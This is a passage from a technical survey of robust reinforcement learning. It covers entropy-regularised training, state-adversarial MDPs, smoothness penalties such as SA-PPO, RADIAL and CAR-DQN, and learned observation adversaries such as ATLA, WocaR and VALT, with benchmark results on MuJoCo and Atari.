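$$\sum_t\log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')},$$

with integrals in place of sums for continuous problems. This quantity is large when the adversary makes common transitions rare. Because the limit applies to an average, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

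To be robust for a positive reward $r$ over $T$ steps, the agent has to train on a different reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr).$$

The logarithm makes low rewards count more heavily. The entropy term favors states with unpredictable outcomes, where the adversary has less to exploit. A designer can ignore this term if every state is equally noisy, but otherwise has to estimate it from a model of the dynamics. The argument then gives

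$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\;\ge\;T\,e^{-\epsilon}\exp\bigl(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r)\bigr).$$

The published theorem omits the factor $e^{-\epsilon}$, which appears when the proof turns the limit on the adversary into a penalty. Without this factor, the bound can be false. In a one-step problem with one action, two equally likely next states and a reward of 1, the agent always earns 1, but the published lower bound is 2. The paper's formula for the budget gives $\epsilon=\log 2$ here, so including the factor corrects the bound to 1. For a fixed budget, the factor does not change which policy has the highest bound.

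The result is only a lower bound because the proof twice replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. If half of the runs have a return of 1 and half have a return of 100, the average return is 50.5, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a return of 10. Training on the bound therefore favors consistent returns, and the resulting policy may not have the best worst-case return.

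If the noise is the same everywhere and $\tau=1$, the same theorem implies that training SAC on an ordinary reward $r$ also trains it for altered dynamics, but under a reward proportional to $e^{Tr}$. With $T=100$, increasing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies that reward by about 22,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee anything about the worst-case return under $r$ itself.

### What the experiments found

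The 2021 experiments tested how MaxEnt policies behave when the environment changes after training. In one, a simulated arm had to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. They used the same code for a MaxEnt agent, with a temperature of 0.01, and a standard agent, with a temperature of 0.00001. The standard agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the MaxEnt agent used many routes and often got past it.

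In another test, the puck jumped in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents did well without the jump regardless of the temperature they were trained at, but only the one trained at the highest temperature withstood the larger jumps.

In a stronger test, both agents had to insert a peg into a hole. A search algorithm looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole for each policy. Both agents succeeded almost every time with small displacements. Only the MaxEnt agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither could handle larger displacements.

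Eysenbach and Levine also compared MaxEnt training with the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues on robots with altered masses. They trained with five random starts and tested each final policy for 30 episodes. With a high temperature, MaxEnt training did at least as well as the PR-MDP and NR-MDP versions and was much simpler because it had no adversary. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy, since the MaxEnt agents used SAC and the others used the older DDPG. The action-robust methods also had mixed results when Nie and colleagues retested them, so matching them is not a demanding standard.

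Reddi and colleagues compare entropy regularization with explicit robust training more directly, because all their agents used SAC. Both RARL and QARL beat SAC alone when the physics changed, QARL by a wide margin. Entropy regularization therefore left considerable room for improvement on those tasks, although their SAC agents may not have used the high temperatures that Eysenbach and Levine recommend.

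### The limits of implicit robustness

A designer who expects a robot's mass to vary by 20 percent can put that range into a simulator or an uncertainty set. With MaxEnt training, the designer can't choose the uncertainty set directly, because the temperature and the resulting policy determine it. The scale of the reward also matters, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

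The set can also exclude plausible disturbances. In a worked example with normally distributed noise, a shift in the next state uses up the adversary's budget in proportion to the square of its size, but the adversary must also make the noise larger. A steady shift with unchanged noise would exceed any finite budget, although a wrong mass or a constant wind could cause such a shift. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that MaxEnt training may not be robust over the KL and H-infinity sets common in other work.

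For dynamics, the budget is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, which suggests that a higher temperature gives more robustness. For rewards, however, a higher temperature shrinks the set of alternatives to a given reward function. In the example with two actions, the set at $\tau=1$ includes the reward function that adds 1 to the reward for both actions. The set at $\tau=2$ excludes it, because an equal increase for both actions must then be at least 1.39.

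Random actions can be dangerous. Suppose a robot chooses at every step between a safe action and one that is worth 5 less because it risks a fall. At $\tau=1$, a MaxEnt policy takes the worse action 0.67 percent of the time, so over 1,000 steps it will almost certainly do so at least once. MaxEnt training can reduce the randomness where mistakes lose more reward. In a navigation task, the policy moved predictably past penalized regions and more randomly afterwards, whereas a standard policy with the same noise added everywhere entered those regions. But a MaxEnt policy never rules out an action completely. Many researchers therefore switch off the randomness after training, and the guarantees for the random policy no longer apply.

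None of these results guarantees robustness to a given budget of sensor error. Under CVaR and exponential utility, the adversary changes only the probabilities of runs that were already possible. A false sensor reading can make a deterministic policy take an action it would never take in the true state, producing a run that had probability zero. The MaxEnt theorem covers changes to the rewards and transitions but assumes that the policy observes the true state. In one of the 2021 experiments, a button appeared to be in the wrong place, and the MaxEnt agent was more robust to this corrupted observation than the standard one. However, the test averaged only ten episodes and used simple offsets instead of a new adversarial error at every step.

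## Perturbed observations and smoothness penalties

A false sensor reading changes what the agent observes but not the state it is in. Zhang and colleagues modelled this in 2020 with the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). For each state $s$, it adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the agent. In experiments, this set usually contains every observation within the budget $\epsilon$ of the true one. The adversary picks $\hat s$ from $B(s)$ and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$.

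An SA-MDP differs from a robust MDP in that its transition probabilities stay fixed. The adversary can only make the agent act as it would in some other state, so the possible damage depends on the policy. False observations cannot affect an agent that ignores them, but that agent can still slip if an adversary lowers the friction. An SA-MDP also differs from a partially observable MDP, where each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. That model covers random sensor noise but not errors chosen to do harm.

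### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state example. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from state 1 and then stays in state 2 forever. With $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted return is 100.

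Now suppose the adversary can show the agent any of the three states. In state 1 it shows state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 it shows state 1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The table gives the discounted return of several policies under the worst adversary.

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
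| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last four policies ignore their observations, so the adversary cannot affect them. Every deterministic policy does worse than the coin toss from at least one starting state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

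### The worst adversary and the best policy

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary planning problem, as in a rectangular robust MDP, except that the adversary's actions are now the observations it can show. The attacked value $\tilde V$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\bigr].$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the solution, for the same reason as in robust value iteration. This also implies that the adversary never needs to randomize. The calculation requires a known model and a manageable number of states. For larger problems, researchers can train an adversary instead, as the next section describes.

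Finding the best policy is harder, and there may be no stationary policy that is best in every state. In the example, an agent can earn 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it always stays there. Since the adversary can show it any state, it must then stay whatever it observes, so it earns nothing from state 1. Any policy that earns something from state 1 earns less than 100 from state 2 or 3. This resembles the difficulty in robust MDPs without rectangularity, because one decision has to work for several states at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a different definition of optimality or policies that use past observations.

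### A bound on the lost return

If the agent acts almost the same way on every observation the adversary can show, the adversary has little influence. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with the bound

$$\max_s\bigl[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\bigr]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr),$$

$$\alpha=2\Bigl[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\max|R|.$$

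Here $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, applied to action probabilities.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower a return by more than 200. The bound therefore gives no information once the total variation distance exceeds about 0.01. (The published proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. Restoring it gives $\alpha=20{,}000$, which makes no practical difference.)

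Small changes in a policy can greatly reduce its expected return. In the earlier example of a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls, false readings that cause a 1 percent chance of falling at each step would lower the expected return from 100 to about 50.

The bound suggests what to penalize in training but does not guarantee good performance. A DQN agent's policy is deterministic, so the total variation distance is either 0 or 1, and the bound becomes useless if the adversary can change the action in even one state.

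### Penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty for each of three training algorithms, and called the resulting algorithms SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. In each, they replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits, which is easier to optimize.

A PPO policy for continuous control draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. The total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so limiting the KL divergence also limits it. For these distributions, the penalty becomes

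$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr).$$

For example, if a motor command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a false reading shifts its mean by 0.1, the penalty for that state is 0.02. The total variation distance is about 0.08, which is small for a control policy but eight times the level at which the bound stops being informative.

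A DDPG policy is deterministic, so the total variation distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined adding a little random noise to each action. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to how far the action moves, and the penalty is

$$\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2,$$

multiplied by a constant.

For DQN, the aim is to keep the best action $a^*$ on top. The penalty for one state is

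$$\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\}.$$

It stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$, a small positive number, on every allowed observation.

The designer chooses how heavily to weight the smoothness penalty in training. Too much smoothness can be harmful. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and should pass on the left if it is slightly left of center, and on the right otherwise. A policy that changes only gradually with the observed position will steer nearly straight ahead, toward the obstacle, when the car is close to the center.

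### Finding the worst observation during training

Each penalty contains a maximum over observations, which training has to estimate at every visited state. For PPO and DDPG, ordinary gradient ascent fails if it starts from the true observation. The penalty in the PPO formula is zero there and positive nearby, so its gradient is zero and the search never moves. Langevin steps solve this by adding random noise to each gradient step, then moving the result back into the allowed set. Zhang and colleagues used ten such steps for PPO and five for DDPG. The search may miss the worst observation, so it can underestimate the penalty.

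Convex relaxation overestimates the penalty instead. It calculates bounds on the values that each layer of the network can produce for any allowed observation, replacing the nonlinear parts of the network with simpler regions that contain them. Reducing the upper bound on the penalty also limits the true penalty, and the same calculation can provide certificates, which a later section covers. The bounds can be loose. For example, if $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method that takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally.

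The DQN version used either convex relaxation or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps without the added noise. Training an Atari agent took about 15 hours with ordinary DQN, 40 hours with PGD and 50 hours with convex relaxation.

### Three attacks for testing the agents

The critic attack from earlier work uses an estimate of action values to find an observation that leads to a bad action. PPO learns only state values, so the critic attack on PPO looks for an observation that resembles a bad state, but that observation may not cause a bad action. The maximal-action-difference attack needs no value estimates and looks for the observation that changes the policy's actions most. The robust Sarsa attack trains new action-value estimates for the finished policy and uses them to look for harmful actions. A penalty during training keeps these estimates from changing sharply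 when the action changes slightly.

The extra penalty in robust Sarsa often makes the attack stronger. On Hopper, the attack lowered an ordinary PPO agent's return to 779 with the penalty but only to 2,757 without it. But the penalty weakened the attack on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body, where the return was 1,036 with it and 716 without it.

### The 2020 results

The table gives each agent's nominal return, followed by its lowest return under five attacks: the three above, random noise, and a combination of robust Sarsa with maximal action difference. The second column shows naive adversarial training, in which the critic attack perturbed half the observations while the agent learned.

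| Task | PPO | PPO with naive adversarial training | SA-PPO, Langevin steps | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

On Humanoid, SA-PPO with Langevin steps kept 92 percent of its nominal return under the worst of these attacks, and its nominal return was higher than PPO's. PPO was a fairly strong baseline because Zhang and colleagues had retuned it on this task, raising its return from about 2,000 to 5,000. On Hopper, however, the worst attack removed 60 percent of SA-PPO's return. These figures depend on the attacks available in 2020, and later attacks lowered some of SA-PPO's returns further.

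Training results vary a lot between random starts, so the team trained at least 15 agents per task with each method. For most SA-PPO agents, the lowest return under attack was higher than for the ordinary agents.

Naive adversarial training produced agents that barely functioned even without an attack, and perturbing every observation made them worse. The team attributes this to unstable training. The critic attack suits PPO poorly, so the experiment does not rule out adversarial training in general. The next section covers methods that train a separate adversary instead.

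For DDPG, the team trained 11 agents per method and reported the one with the median attacked return. SA-DDPG with Langevin steps raised the worst attacked return on Ant from 142 to 2,007, and the nominal return from 1,487 to 2,186. On InvertedPendulum, SA-DDPG with convex relaxation kept the full return of 1,000 under every attack tested, compared with 423 for Langevin steps and 92 for ordinary DDPG.

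In the Atari game Pong, PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level lowered ordinary DQN's score from 21 to −21, while SA-DQN stayed at 21. A DQN agent trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one. On Freeway, SA-DQN with convex relaxation did worse than ordinary DQN without attacks, scoring 30 to DQN's 34, but under attack it still scored 30 while DQN scored 0.

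### The same penalty for faster learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, arrived at almost the same penalty, but their goal was to help agents learn from less data. In many physical tasks, similar states call for similar actions, so penalizing abrupt changes in action rules out many poor policies. Their method, SR²L, also searches for the nearby observation that most changes the policy's output.

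For TRPO, SR²L averages the KL divergences in both directions. The two are equal for normal distributions with the same covariance, so this penalty matches SA-PPO's apart from a constant. The search starts from a random nearby observation, which also avoids the zero gradient at the true observation. For DDPG, Shen and colleagues tried penalizing either the policy or the critic. The critic's penalty is $(Q(s,a)-Q(\hat s,a))^2$ at the worst nearby observation, which makes the estimated value of an action vary less between nearby observations.

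The team trained ten agents per method on each of four MuJoCo tasks. The smoothed TRPO agents had a higher average return on all four, so the penalty improved ordinary performance on these tasks. The evidence on robustness is more limited, since the team tested only Swimmer and HalfCheetah, using random noise and perturbations that changed the policy's action as much as possible. Returns fell more slowly for the smoothed agents, but the second test used the same quantity that training penalized, and an attack can be harmful without changing the action much.

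### Penalizing only the changes that matter

Some changes of action are harmless because both actions are about equally good. RADIAL-RL, the method that Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes this into account. For each state it calculates a lower limit $\underline Q$ and an upper limit $\overline Q$ on every action's estimated value over all allowed observations. If $a$ is the action the agent took, the DQN version adds the loss

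$$\sum_y D_y\,\max\bigl\{0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\bigr\},$$

where $D_y=\max\{0,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\}$ measures how much worse action $y$ is. The loss is large when a much worse action could come close to overtaking $a$.

Suppose three actions have estimated values of 10, 9.9 and 4, and a perturbation can move each estimate by up to 2. The second action can easily overtake the first, but it adds only $0.1\times3.95$, or about 0.4, to the loss. The third cannot overtake the first, but it falls short of the required safety margin and adds $6\times1=6$. SA-DQN's penalty would respond to the second action instead, although choosing that action lowers the estimated value by only 0.1.

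This weighting does not apply to continuous actions, so the PPO version uses the lowest possible probability of each action that did better than expected and the highest possible probability of each action that did worse.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL-DQN with SA-DQN on four Atari games, training both against changes of one brightness level per pixel. The difference was clearest on RoadRunner. Under PGD attacks of one level, both scored about 44,000. At three levels, RADIAL-DQN scored 39,560 and SA-DQN 20,170, and at five levels, RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820 and SA-DQN 3,350. RADIAL also needs less compute to calculate the limits, and it trained in a total of 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

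The PGD attack used here is designed only to change the agent's action, regardless of the effect on return. It sometimes raised the score, because the original action was not the best one. Good results against it are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than good results against an attack designed to lower returns.

The team also tested agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On new levels of the game FruitBot, PPO and RADIAL-PPO both scored 26.1 without attacks. With changes of up to five brightness levels, PPO fell to 8.5 and RADIAL-PPO only to 25.8. On the training levels of another game, Jumper, RADIAL lowered the score without attacks from 8.7 to 6.6.

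On MuJoCo, the published tests used only the maximal-action-difference attack. RADIAL-PPO beat SA-PPO on Walker and Hopper, but ordinary PPO did best on HalfCheetah at every attack budget except the largest. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later compared the methods under more attacks, including learned ones. RADIAL-PPO's worst return was 426 on Walker and 993 on Hopper, compared with 997 and 1,286 for SA-PPO. So RADIAL's advantage seems more reliable for DQN than for continuous control.

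### When the ordinary best policy is already robust

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) question whether an agent has to choose between robustness and ordinary performance. They assume that every observation the adversary can show has the same best action as the true state. A policy that is optimal without an adversary then takes the best action under any attack, so it is also the best robust policy. The three-state example violates this assumption because the adversary can show a state whose best action is the opposite of the true state's.

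Li and colleagues argue that violations are rare in complex tasks. However, if action values change continuously, two actions must have equal value somewhere between a state where one is best and a state where the other is best. The assumption fails in a band around each of these boundaries. Even if the band is a small part of the state space, it can matter a lot. For example, an agent that balances a pole by pushing left or right spends much of its time near the boundary. One wrong push there does little harm, but an adversary can cause many in a row.

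If the ordinary best policy is robust, the fragility of DQN agents must come from errors in learning it. DQN minimizes an average error, which can be small even if some estimates are badly wrong. Suppose the estimates are off by 10 in one state out of a thousand and exact elsewhere. The average error is 0.01, but if every state has one of these states within the adversary's reach, an attack can succeed everywhere. Keeping the largest error small avoids this problem.

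Their method, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest error with the loss

$$\sum_i w_i\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Bigl|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Bigr|.$$

For each recorded transition, CAR-DQN finds the nearby observation where the estimate is furthest from the target. The weight $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, so transitions with large errors count more. With $\lambda=1$, errors of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Training all nearby observations toward the same target also makes the estimates smooth, although CAR-DQN has no separate smoothness penalty.

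The table gives RoadRunner scores from the 2025 paper. The robust agents all use convex relaxation and were trained against changes of one brightness level. The last three columns show scores under PGD attacks of increasing size.

| Method | No attack | One level | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
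| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

CAR-DQN did best without attacks and at the attack budget it was trained for, while RADIAL-DQN did better against larger perturbations. On BankHeist at five levels, CAR-DQN scored highest with 1,191, compared with 1,093 for RADIAL-DQN and 1,030 for SA-DQN. All three started from the same ordinary agent, and training took about 14 hours for CAR-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN and 27 for SA-DQN.

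The experiments only partly support the explanation based on the largest error. Agents trained on the ordinary average error scored 0 on RoadRunner under attack. But when Li and colleagues kept the search for the worst nearby observation and weighted all transitions equally, the agent scored 36,760, compared with 48,230 for the full method. Using only the transition with the largest error lowered the score to 24,540. Most of the robustness therefore came from training on perturbed observations, and the weighting added a smaller gain.

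The 2025 paper extends the method to PPO. On Walker, the version of CAR-PPO that searches with PGD had a worst return of 4,303 over six attacks, compared with 997 for SA-PPO. On HalfCheetah, it had 4,860 compared with 1,443. The gains on Hopper and Ant were smaller. The Walker result depends heavily on $\lambda$. The reported agent used $\lambda = 100$, and agents trained with 10 and 1,000 had worst returns of 1,098 and 1,362.

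## Training against a learned observation adversary

Smoothness penalties address only the first of two reasons why false observations do harm. The first is that a tiny change in a neural network's input may lead to a very different action. The second is that the policy itself may be fragile, for example because it walks a robot so close to a ledge that one wrong step causes a fall. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, separates the two weaknesses and introduces a training method aimed at the second.

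### A fragile policy without a neural network

The paper's example is a gridworld, a small board where the agent moves from cell to cell. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. It stores its policy in a lookup table, so there is no neural network whose errors could affect its choices. Without an adversary, it takes the best path to the target.

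The adversary may report only a cell directly above, below, left or right of the agent's true cell. These false reports are enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly and keep it from ever reaching the target.

Smoothing can't solve this problem. The best move often differs between neighboring cells, and a policy that made the same move in every pair of neighboring cells would make the same move everywhere on the board.

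### Finding the worst adversary for a given agent

The equation for the attacked value in the previous section requires known transition probabilities, which a learner on a task like Ant does not have. The team therefore lets the adversary learn by trial and error. For a fixed policy $\pi$, it faces an ordinary MDP in which showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ has the transition probabilities and expected reward

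$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,R(s,a).$$

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the attack. The adversary is a network, trained with PPO, that reads the true state and outputs a change to each observed number, clipped to the budget $\epsilon$. Training it doesn't require the policy's gradients, but does require running the agent many times with access to the true states and rewards.

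The learned attack was stronger than robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack. On HalfCheetah, robust Sarsa lowered an ordinary PPO agent's return from 7,117 to 489, while the learned adversary made the agent run backwards and lowered its return to −660. The learned adversary also lowered returns more for agents trained with a smoothness penalty. One such agent, SA-PPO, had a return on Walker of 3,808 under robust Sarsa and 2,908 under the learned adversary.

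### Why memory helps the agent

If the adversary is held fixed while the agent learns, each true state produces false observations with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP. This is harder than the agent's problem in RARL, where the agent sees the true state and a fixed opponent is part of the environment's dynamics.

With partial observability, the best action usually depends on the past. Suppose an adversary reports cell 5 whether the agent is in cell 4 or cell 6. A policy that uses only the latest observation has to treat the two cells alike. If the policy also has a record that the agent just left cell 3, it can determine that the agent is in cell 4.

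The team ran a solver for small partially observable problems on the gridworld with its adversary. The solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost canceled the effect of the attack. However, this policy was computed for one adversary, and another could report the cells by a different rule. Exact solvers are also far too slow for a simulated robot, so the team used LSTM networks as policies.

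### Alternating training

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) follows the same procedure as RARL, except that the adversary changes the agent's observations instead of applying forces. In the experiments, the agent and adversary took turns, each making one PPO update on new experience while the other stayed fixed. The agent's value network also received the perturbed observations. Giving it the true states during training made the results worse.

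The table shows the lowest average return across six kinds of attack, including the learned adversary. The last column gives results for ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty.

| Task | PPO | PPO with LSTM | SA-PPO | ATLA without memory | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
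| Walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |

An LSTM agent trained without an adversary was about as fragile as ordinary PPO, and slightly worse on HalfCheetah. But adding an LSTM's memory to ATLA raised its return under attack on all four tasks, most of all on Walker. The agent therefore seems to need training on false observations before it can use memory to resist them.

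The results also fit the distinction between the two weaknesses. On Ant, where the agent observes 111 numbers, adding the smoothness penalty to ATLA with memory raised the score from 716 to 3,765. With so many inputs to perturb, the network's sensitivity was probably the larger problem. On Walker, where the agent observes 17 numbers, the penalty added 20 points. On Hopper, the team tried increasingly strong penalties without an adversary and never matched ATLA.

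Each figure comes from one of 21 agents trained in the same way. The team ranked the 21 by their lowest return under four simpler attacks, took the median agent, and then trained 100 to 200 adversaries against it with different settings. Robust Sarsa used another 30 value networks per agent. Reporting the median agent is much stricter than reporting the best run, although that agent may not be the median under the learned attacks. Returns also varied a lot between episodes. The ATLA agent that averaged 2,485 on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 1,488.

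ATLA trained for 5 million steps on HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, while PPO trained for 2 million. The team found that training PPO for longer made no difference under strong attacks, so the extra steps do not explain the gains. Progress was uneven during training. On Walker, the full method's return under the robust Sarsa attack was 1,744 after 40 percent of training, 739 after 60 percent and 3,239 at the end.

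The learned adversary was not always the strongest attack on the trained agents. For the agents in the last column, the robust Sarsa attack reduced returns more on HalfCheetah and Walker. No attack with the same budget can beat an optimal adversary, so the learned adversary was not optimal on these tasks. PA-AD, a stronger attack covered in a later section, lowers many of the returns in the table.

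### Estimating the worst case without a second learner

ATLA has to collect separate experience for its adversary. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this by estimating the worst case from the agent's own experience. The idea behind their method, WocaR-RL, is that a false observation matters only through the action it causes. If $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some allowed observation could trigger in state $s'$, a second critic can train toward

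$$y=r+\gamma\min_{a\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a).$$

Exact calculations with this target converge to the policy's true value under the worst attack. For a neural network, convex relaxation gives a range that contains every action an attack could cause, but the range may be too wide. The estimated value may therefore be too low but not too high, apart from the critic's approximation errors.

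Suppose two routes home each earn 10, but one passes next to a pit. The agent's actions are equally sensitive to false observations on both routes, so the ordinary critic and a smoothness penalty both treat the routes the same. The new critic gives the route by the pit a much lower value because the adversary can cause the agent to take an action that leads into it. WocaR-RL trains the policy on a weighted combination of the two critics, so the agent learns to stay away from the pit.

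The method also has a smoothness penalty, weighted by the difference between the best and worst action values in each state. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action matters little.

The next table compares WocaR-RL with ATLA, which here includes memory and the smoothness penalty. The table shows the lowest return under random noise, maximal action difference, robust Sarsa and ATLA's learned adversary.

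| Task | ATLA, full training | ATLA, same steps as WocaR | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 | 4,074 | 5,319 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 2,045 | 3,822 |
| Walker | 3,239 | 2,092 | 3,770 |
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,542 | 2,390 |

With full training, ATLA performs nearly as well as WocaR on Ant, where the difference is smaller than the spread between episodes. WocaR's advantage in training steps and time is clearer. On Hopper, it needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.6 hours for ATLA. On Ant, it needed 7.5 million steps and 8.7 hours, compared with 10 million steps and 12.8 hours for ATLA.

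Under attack on Walker, a WocaR agent lowered its body to stay stable, while an agent trained with PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA with a stronger adversary, hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker, the problem that adversary populations address in RARL.

WocaR-RL also works with DQN. ATLA has no DQN version because training a second learner on screen images takes so much computation. WocaR-DQN trained in 18 hours, about half the time SA-DQN took. On RoadRunner, one attack changed pixels by up to three brightness levels to make the best action look less attractive. WocaR-DQN scored 10,545 under this attack, RADIAL-DQN 8,476 and SA-DQN 4,214. All three had scored about 44,000 without an attack, so WocaR-DQN still lost about three quarters of its score.

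### Deriving the adversary from the agent's own critic

PPO discards its data after each update. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC usually need far fewer environment steps because they store and reuse past transitions. They are poorly suited to ATLA because the adversary has to learn to attack the current agent, while the stored data come from earlier versions of it.

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, published in June 2025, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues remove the adversary's learning problem altogether. The agent's gain is the adversary's loss, so the value to the adversary of showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is simply

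$$-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the agent's critic and already accounts for later attacks. One critic therefore serves both players.

Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), uses an adversary that, like QARL's, favors harmful choices but doesn't always make the worst one. In the version called VALT-SOFT, a network learns to show each observation $\hat s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha}$, where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the value the agent can expect after seeing it. VALT-EPS instead mixes random observations with the worst one gradient steps can find.

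The team tested each method's median agent under eight attacks, including PA-AD. The table gives the lowest average return over 20 episodes.

| Task | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 | 1,566 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Ant | 2,408 | −637 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 |
| Walker | 2,359 | 3,791 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
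| Hopper | 1,806 | 1,575 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 |

VALT trained for 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the task, and ATLA for 10 or 20 million. At least one version of VALT beat ATLA on every task, so training on less data did not reduce robustness.

Part of this success comes from using SAC. On Hopper, SAC without any robust training had a worst return of 2,979, almost the same as VALT-SOFT. On Walker, SAC with only a smoothness penalty did best. On Ant, PPO with a smoothness penalty was more robust than VALT, reaching 3,196 after 10 million steps. VALT's clearest gain was on HalfCheetah, where SAC alone had a worst return of −51.

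Simply using SAC in the alternating procedure worked less well. With a SAC agent and a PPO adversary, the worst return was 1,823 on HalfCheetah and −354 on Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that such training rarely reaches the balance point between the two players, and that VALT's less extreme adversary makes learning more stable.

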